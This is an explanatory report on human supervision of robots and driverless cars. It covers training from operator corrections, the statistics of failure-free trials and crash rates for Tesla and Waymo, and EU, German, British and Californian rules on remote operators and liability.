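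### When worse takeovers can still be safer

A reliable robot with an inattentive supervisor may still be safer than an unreliable one with an alert supervisor. What matters is how many failures get past both of them:

uncaught failures = failures × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

The table uses invented figures for 10,000 hours of work.

| Robot | Failures | Share the supervisor catches | Uncaught failures |
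|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Somewhat more reliable | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Much more reliable | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Much more reliable, with no supervisor | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The somewhat better robot is the most dangerous of the four. It fails less than half as often as the original, but its supervisor misses three times the share of failures. The much better robot is safer than the original even without a supervisor, because the original's supervisor misses one failure in ten. Any robot that fails less than a tenth as often as the original will have fewer uncaught failures, even if nobody supervises it.

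This is a strong argument for accepting worse takeovers, but it treats all failures as equally harmful. The failures that remain in a very reliable robot may be the strangest ones. If each did four times as much harm as one of the original robot's, the three uncaught failures would equal 12 of the original's, and the original robot would be safer.

The calculation also leaves out harm that supervisors cause. In Austin, the Waymo car had correctly stopped for the school bus before a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. If needless or mistaken interventions caused three accidents in 10,000 hours, the much better robot would have six in total with a supervisor and five without one.

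The share of failures that a supervisor catches is the hardest figure to measure. Five failures in 10,000 hours are too few to tell whether she catches 40% or 80% of them. The owners could stage failures to test her, but Bainbridge warns that operators will not trust a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops and how easily the machine can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If people have several minutes to work out what is wrong, they can take over by hand. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concludes that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

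## How human interventions and test records extend a robot's authority

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, she also demonstrates what it should have done. If engineers record her correction and retrain the robot on it, the robot should need the same help less often. Eventually its owners may want to let it work without her, and they would then need to decide what test record would justify that.

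### Training a robot on its own mistakes

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record a person doing the job and train a neural network, called a policy, to choose the same actions. Suppose someone spends a week steering a delivery robot along the middle of pavements. The recordings will contain almost no examples near the kerb. When the robot later steers itself, a small error can take it towards the kerb, where it has few examples to imitate and is more likely to make another error.

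Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions per trip, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a first mistake at each. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.1 wrong decisions per trip. If every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is 4.9. Doubling the trip to 200 decisions raises the average to 0.2 with immediate recovery and to about 19 without recovery.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced an algorithm that teaches recovery in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

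1. Engineers train a first policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. The robot does the job, with the expert choosing some of the actions.
3. The expert goes through the situations the robot got into and labels each with the action she would have chosen.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture in step 2 as

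π = β × π\* + (1 − β) × π̂

where π\* is the expert's policy, π̂ is the robot's current policy and β is the expert's share. Engineers usually start with β at 1 and reduce it each round, so the robot increasingly has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert. After 15 rounds of training, the policy no longer fell off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on, because the laps were so similar.

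### Letting the supervisor choose when to correct

DAgger is awkward for a human expert. To label each situation with the correct action as it happens, she has to move a joystick that does not control the robot, so she cannot see whether her steering would have worked. A partly trained robot on a real pavement could also hit someone while she is labelling.

In 2019 Michael Kelly and colleagues published HG-DAgger, a human-triggered version of DAgger. The supervisor watches the robot, takes over when she thinks it is unsafe, steers it back to a good position and then returns control. This is ordinary traded control, except that the stretches she steers, and only those, become new training examples.

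The quality of the lessons depends on the supervisor. If she takes over very early, the robot gets few examples of recovering from serious trouble. The robot also learns her mistakes. A company that trained its cars on the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would teach its whole fleet to pass stopped school buses, so someone needs to check corrections before the robots learn from them.

In other versions, the robot decides when to call the supervisor, for example when the situation is unlike its training examples. If it fails to detect that it needs help, it gets neither help nor a correction to learn from.

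Corrections also become scarce as the robot improves. A fleet that travels 1,000 kilometres a day and needs help every 10 kilometres produces 100 corrections a day. Once it needs help only every 1,000 kilometres, it produces one a day. The remaining problems are likely to be more varied, so each correction may prevent fewer later failures. Engineers can partly make up for this by staging or simulating rare situations.

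### Choosing which robot to teach

When several robots need help at once, the supervisor's choice of which to help first affects what the fleet learns. Suppose one delivery robot is stuck at an ordinary kerb, which would take her 30 seconds to resolve. Another has stopped at a new type of barrier that the city has just installed at 200 crossings, and helping it would take two minutes. If the robots cannot learn, she should help the robot at the kerb first, because this shortens the average wait. If they can learn, correcting the robot at the barrier may be worth more, because it could prevent hundreds of later calls.

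*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) notes that most research on human-robot teams and queues had assumed fixed policies. Its software instead ranks the robots by how much they need a person and assigns the available supervisors in that order. One version puts robots that have broken a safety rule first, then those that are unsure or likely to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, this achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The advantage would be smaller for a company with enough operators to help every robot.

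### What robots have learned from corrections

In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues published SRT-H, a surgical robot that carries out part of a gallbladder removal. Its upper policy turns camera images into an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder or move the left arm slightly, and its lower policy turns that instruction into movements. A surgeon can therefore correct the robot by speech alone, and engineers can use the corrections to train the upper policy.

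Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders taken from pigs. It completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each without human help, often by correcting its own errors, but it was slower than a surgeon. The organs were not in a living animal, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing.

Supervisors can also correct robots that learn by trial and error. Also in 2025, Jianlan Luo and colleagues reported robot arms that practised tasks such as fitting parts into a computer's circuit board while a person stepped in when needed. After one to two and a half hours of practice, the arms succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained only by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. Trial and error rewards an arm for finishing sooner, whereas imitation alone doesn't reward it for becoming faster than its teacher.

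The company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model. A second network estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to completion, so the robot could learn from its failures as well as from human takeovers. The method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

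By November 2026 this had become a common source of training data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes how training sets have grown from tens of thousands of human-steered episodes to tens of thousands of hours from many kinds of robot, supplemented by the robots' own attempts. Huang and colleagues point out that even a well-trained model of this type needs a safety filter.

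### Remote operators in people's homes

Homes are hard to cover with laboratory examples because every kitchen is different. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. If NEO cannot do a chore on its own, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it using a virtual-reality headset. The company can then use the recording for training. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, a person steered it through every chore she saw.

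The customer is therefore letting a stranger look around the house. According to 1X, its operators cannot take control without the owner's approval, and owners can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people. These measures give the owner some control, but a guest or a child in the room has not agreed to be watched. A light on the robot can show that someone is operating it, but this only helps visitors who know what the light means.

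Agreeing to a session also does not mean agreeing to everything that later happens to the recording. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in online groups. Contract workers in Venezuela who were labeling the pictures for training had posted them. The people in the homes had agreed to let the robots record, but probably did not expect this. A company can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the recordings and how long it keeps them, but deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

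### How many trials without a failure are enough

Fewer corrections are a sign of progress, but they do not show that a robot is ready to work alone. For that, its owners need an upper limit on how often it might fail. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is given by

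(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a robot that completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 630, and the robot's owners would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

SRT-H's eight successes show that the robot can do the procedure, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 31% on its failure rate, or almost one operation in three. Counting all 136 steps as separate trials would lower the limit to about 2% per step, but steps on the same organ are not independent, because unusual anatomy in one gallbladder could make several steps fail together.

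Like calibration cases, the trials also have to resemble the robot's future work, so 3,000 crossings of one junction on dry afternoons provide little evidence of how well it will cross in the rain at night.

Very rare failures require an enormous amount of testing. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

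### Why intervention counts mislead

Developers often report how far a robot travels between interventions, because interventions are more common than accidents and give results sooner. But the number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Suppose a robot would have five accidents in 1,000 hours without supervision. A cautious supervisor takes over 40 times and prevents all five, while a relaxed one takes over eight times and prevents four. Measured by interventions, the robot looks five times better under the relaxed supervisor, even though it had an accident.

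California published the best-known statistics of this kind. Companies testing automated cars there had to report each disengagement, meaning each time the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Each company judged for itself which takeovers had been necessary. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, compared with about one per 206 miles the year before. Waymo reported one per 13,219 miles in 2019.

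Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, the true figure could plausibly be from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the data do not show that Baidu's cars were better than Waymo's. They also do not show that Baidu's software had improved almost 90-fold in a year, because the routes and the reasons for taking over may have changed too.

Engineers can learn more from each takeover by simulating what would have happened without it. In 2020 Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, most of it with a trained operator on board. The cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts, and the simulations added 29 that the operators had probably prevented. The actual contacts were therefore fewer than half of those likely without the takeovers. The method depends on how realistically the software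 simulates other road users, who might have swerved or braked.

Software updates also complicate the test record, because trials add up only if they test the same system. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour even in situations unrelated to the correction. If a robot makes 500 trips a week and its owners retrain it every week, no version completes 3,000 trials. Retraining therefore makes supervision less necessary but also weakens the evidence for removing it. Engineers can rerun old test cases on each new version, but this only covers situations they have already thought of or met. They could also stop updating the robot while they test it, but this would leave known faults in place.

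### How Tesla removed its onboard monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In December it tested cars with nobody inside. The first public rides without a monitor followed on 22 January 2026, as Levin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said "a few unsupervised vehicles" were mixed into the fleet, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026).

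In March, Electrek (2026) reported that about 35 cars still had a monitor with a finger on a kill switch, and only one drove without a monitor. By August the monitors seemed to be gone. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that volunteers had tracked 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks and found no monitor on any ride.

Sending out a few unsupervised cars first limits the harm if they perform badly. It could also provide good evidence, because a company could compare cars running the same software on the same streets, with and without monitors. Tesla has not published such a comparison. The table combines figures from several sources.

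| Tesla robotaxis | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, first eight months | about 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to late July 2026 | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
| Without monitors, August and September | about 1.6 million | 15 | 107,000 |

The first row is from Fortune (2026), which had to rely on an estimated mileage. The crash counts in the other rows are from Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter that analyses crash reports to NHTSA. Driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August, but the distance driven grew faster, so crashes per mile fell by more than half. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that the distance rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million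 by the end of September. Motorhead nevertheless presents the rise in monthly crashes as a sign of declining safety.

These figures do not show that the cars are safer without monitors than they were with them. Tesla had updated the software and expanded to other cities in the meantime, and as Electrek notes, the monitors presumably prevented some crashes that would otherwise appear in the first row.

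How the cars compare with human drivers depends largely on what counts as a crash. Fortune calculated that the 14 crashes were four times the human rate by Tesla's figures for human drivers, and eight times the rate by an NHTSA estimate. Both comparisons are probably too harsh. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, which is roughly the human rate by Tesla's figures and roughly twice the rate by NHTSA's estimate.

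Severity labels can mislead too. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a minor injury with hospitalization in Dallas in September. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's new Cybercab. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four of them happened during driverless service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two crashes with injuries were in faster tests with a driver on board.

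Companies can also define incidents in a way that flatters their record. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports the company's July announcement. Elluswamy said that in any reported incidents, Tesla's cars were stationary when others hit them. Motorhead counts nine driverless crashes from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes a video, filmed by a passenger in August, of one of the cars driving through a row of plastic bollards. A human monitor might have stopped the car, but if the damage was slight, the incident may never appear in the crash data.

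Remote operators still steered the cars at times after the monitors were removed. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering, three of them after the first driverless rides in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A count of crashes caused by the software would leave these out, although they happened because the car needed a person.

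### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's record is much longer. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

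The comparison includes crashes that were other drivers' fault. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the places where its cars drive most, because busy streets are more dangerous. It also raises the human rate for crashes with injuries to account for the roughly one-third that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's 0.67.

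In IIHS's independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. That reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because, unlike Waymo, they did not volunteer their mileage.

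Evidence about a single city can be weak even when the total across all cities is large. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars had driven there. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The 87% reduction in all injury crashes in Atlanta is much more certain because it is based on many more crashes.

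The total also covers many versions of the software. Waymo writes that it decides beforehand whether a new version is safe enough, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by test results) rather than these statistics. The next table shows why it could not wait for crash data instead. For each type of crash, the table gives the distance a new version would have to drive without one to show a lower rate than human drivers, and how long this would take at 4 million miles a week, Waymo's approximate pace in June (Waymo, 2026).

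| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million miles | 3.3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million miles | 3.6 weeks |
| Death (RAND's estimate) | 0.011 | 275 million miles | 16 months |

If a crash does occur, the test takes longer. A company can reduce the danger by giving the new version to 5% of its cars first, but those cars would need four weeks to collect the evidence on injuries that the whole fleet could collect in 1.4 days. The company could not wait 16 months for evidence on deaths, because it would have replaced the software long before then.

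The record also applies only to the conditions the cars have driven in. Waymo's human benchmark excludes motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Even in those conditions, crash statistics can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone. Waymo's cars were repeatedly passing stopped school buses at a time when its injury figures were far better than those of human drivers.

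## Who must be able to intervene and who is responsible

The law can require a company to keep someone who is able to intervene, even if a good test record may persuade the company to let its robots work without supervisors. Some rules require only that this person have a way to stop the machine, while others require that they be able to approve its plans. The rules also differ on who pays, or goes to court, when nobody intervenes in time.

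### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide whom to hire and AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

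1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
2. remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

If the pipeline robot came under this article, a button that cut power to its thrusters would not satisfy the last point, because the robot could then drift into the pipe. The third point would require the display to give the operator some way to judge why the robot had classified a dark patch as damage.

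The second point is the weakest. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people followed a wrong diagnosis after checking the readings that contradicted it, and it is not obvious that a reminder about automation bias would have helped them. Waymo's simulations suggest that its onboard operators prevented many collisions or other contacts, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in arguing that the Act relies on oversight without any evidence that it works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* gives a more moderate warning, quoting an expert who complains that many people stop worrying about an AI system once a human checks it.

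Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply on 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many robots. The AI Act leaves most road vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the Omnibus did the same for machinery.

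### A supervisor who can only start, stop or park the machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most factory and warehouse robots but excludes military machines, aircraft, seagoing ships and ordinary road vehicles. Unusually, it defines a supervisor's powers precisely.

An annex to the European Union's regulation covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The supervisor of a warehouse robot, for example, may use this function only to start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. The robot must keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders,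 and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

This gives the supervisor less authority over the robot's movements than a Tesla remote operator has over a car, but the robot is allowed to work only while she is present. A warehouse robot that loses its connection would probably have to stop, even if it could finish the job alone.

The annex allows the supervisor to act only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. That is sensible for starting or moving a robot. Read literally, however, it also bars her from stopping the robot remotely when the camera fails, which is when she may most want to. A careful manufacturer would make the robot stop by itself whenever the picture is lost.

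The annex also requires the information to give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, but it sets no limit on how many machines she may supervise. The drone pilots had a view of every drone, yet they lost track of the overall situation with more than ten.

Before the Omnibus, a robot with an AI safety component would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. The manufacturer could have needed one assessment for the AI and another for the whole machine. Now the Machinery Regulation is the main law for both.

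Under the new wording, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must write requirements matching the AI Act's, including those on human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission will have to reconcile two ideas of oversight, because Article 14 of the AI Act expects a person to be able to reverse a system's output, while the supervisor of a mobile machine may only start it, stop it or park it.

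### What the remote person must be able to do on the road

Road rules do not agree on whether the person at a distance is a driver, an adviser or part of a company's safety system.

| Rule | What the person or company must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | Switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres | In force since 2021 |
| Germany, remote driver | Drive the vehicle from a control station | In force since December 2025, as a five-year trial |
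| Great Britain, operator of a car with no responsible person inside | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | Act passed in 2024; the government's target for the full scheme is the second half of 2027 |
| California, remote assistant | Immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow emergency crews' instructions | Adopted in April 2026 |
| California, remote driver | The same, and drive the car | Adopted in April 2026; must be in the US from July 2028 |
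| US, Senator Markey's planned bill | Meet standards for location, signal delay and qualifications | Announced in March 2026, apparently not yet introduced |

Germany's technical supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends her the data she needs to judge it. The law requires the car to alert her early enough for her to respond. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. This protects people from a bad order only if the car can detect the danger, and the Waymo car in Austin could not detect it in the case of the school bus.

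A German remote driver, by contrast, has the legal duties of a driver. The law therefore attaches different duties to advising and driving, as most of the companies that answered Markey would want. This means a company has to know at any moment whether its staff are advising or driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the duty on a licensed company. The Act leaves most details of staffing and equipment to later regulations, so a company could use remote assistants, recovery crews or both. It also covers cars that carry a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over. The car must give the user-in-charge enough time to respond to a request to take over. Until that time runs out, she is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives.

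Senator Markey wants national standards in the United States. His office announced that he was working on a bill and asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In the report on his investigation, his office argues that a car with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. That is reasonable, because a person in the car can still act if the radio link fails.

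### How California responded to stalled robotaxis

California has the most detailed rules, which its DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test a car with a safety driver on board, for 50,000 miles if it is an ordinary car. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison, people would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so the mileage alone cannot show that a car is ready to drive without a supervisor. The company must also submit a safety case.

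Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official's message, direct their cars to leave an emergency area. State law requires the person who answers to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". In practice this probably means being able to look up any car's position and condition quickly, since nobody could have situational awareness of thousands of cars in the sense psychologists use the term.

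The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that remote assistants and remote drivers need training and a valid driving licence. The licence may be foreign, so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles, although taxi drivers have one.

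The rules also change what the public can learn. Companies now report hard braking during tests, system failures and "immobilizations" instead of disengagements, which were a poor measure of safety. An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an assistant's answer and then drives on by itself does not count. Most of the stoppages in the San Francisco blackout might therefore have gone unreported, since people are known to have retrieved cars in only a small share of cases.

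A second law, SB 1246, deals with such failures more directly. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, cites the blackout and an earlier case in August 2025, when a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars off. They must also immediately send a technician to any car that is blocking traffic after a crash or breakdown.

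The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States, although its opening findings call for both to be there. How a company describes a tool can therefore affect where the people using it may work. Waymo does not count its tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder as remote driving. If regulators decided that it was, only agents in the United States could use it.

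The penalties are modest. A city can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician as required, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If all three cars known to have got in the way of emergency crews during the blackout had met that test, the second penalty would have totaled at most $30,000. Neither penalty applies to a shortage of remote staff. But a company must certify that it meets the staffing rule before the DMV will renew its permit, and the DMV can now shrink a company's fleet or limit its hours. These powers are probably a stronger threat than the fines, because the company earns money from every trip.

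No state rule in California sets a ratio of cars to remote staff. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill in the District of Columbia that would let the city's regulator set one and limit remote operators' hours. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026. A fixed ratio would be easy to inspect, but it could be too strict for cars that rarely need help and too loose during a blackout. California's requirement to answer every request adapts better to demand, as long as someone measures the waiting times.

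### Drones beyond sight, and weapons

In the United States, the pilot of a small drone must normally keep it in sight, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed exceptions case by case. The rules it proposed in August 2025, known as Part 108, would make longer flights routine, with the drones largely flying themselves. A "flight coordinator" would oversee them and intervene through simplified commands instead of flying by hand, and an "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the safety of the company's flights as a whole. The company would hold the permission and much of the responsibility that a pilot has now, which resembles Britain's approach to driverless cars.

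Military rules are much less specific. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, much as the supervisor of a warehouse robot sets boundaries in advance. The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that must react within seconds, such as missile defences, but it also makes a violation hard to prove.

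International rules are at an earlier stage. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

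### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

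One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the signal meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. They did make mistakes, including cutting back the emergency cooling water, but they were acting on a misleading display.

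The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder test, because the operator was streaming a television show and could have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

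The operator therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests. The way punishment was divided fits the definition better. Uber had removed the second operator, disabled the car's own emergency braking and rarely checked its camera recordings, yet only the person at the wheel faced criminal charges. A prosecutor may find it much easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime.

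In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on crashed and killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for his dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla contested the verdict. A civil jury can split responsibility this way, unlike a criminal court, which has to decide whether each defendant is guilty.

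Removing the human operator prevents them from becoming a scapegoat, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is held responsible for the design. When a Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco, there was no driver to blame. Cruise lost its driverless permits after claims that it had shown regulators the crash but not the dragging, and it later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to NHTSA. That fine did not penalize the company for how its car drove.

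### Laws that make companies answer for the machine

Several laws now place more responsibility on companies. Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge gives individuals the clearest protection. In Britain, the company behind an automated car can face penalties for how the car drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds certain safety information. A victim can claim from the car's insurer without proving who was at fault, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

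In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. A new EU directive on defective products covers software as well as hardware and makes it easier for victims to obtain technical evidence from manufacturers. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Traffic offences need different rules because a driverless car has no driver for police to ticket. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the driving system as the operator under its traffic laws. A citation for the school bus incident in Austin would go to the company, not to the agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer.

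California's police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This power starts on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The system is still weak. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the police need not send the DMV a copy, so it is unclear how the agency would discover a missing notice. The rules also set no specific penalty, whereas a human driver who ran a red light would get a fine and could eventually lose her licence.

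Even when the company is liable, operators can face consequences that discourage carelessness. Their employer can still retrain or dismiss them, as Uber did. A law can also protect people from blame for failures they could not prevent while leaving them responsible for deliberate misconduct. The greater danger may be that a large company treats small penalties as a cost of business.

### When a person can carry out a duty to oversee

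A duty to intervene is meaningful only if the person has time to act, information about what is wrong and the power to change the outcome.

| Case | Time | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber operator in Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds if she watched the road, 0.2 seconds after the alarm | Road visible through the windscreen | Steering wheel and brakes |
| Operators at Three Mile Island | More than two hours before the leak was stopped | Misleading light | Could close a backup valve |
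| Waymo agent in Austin | Probably enough, as the bus was standing still | Not yet disclosed | Could answer the car's question |
| Waymo agents in the blackout | Too little for the number of requests | A view from each car, but a growing queue | Could advise cars, but not clear the traffic |

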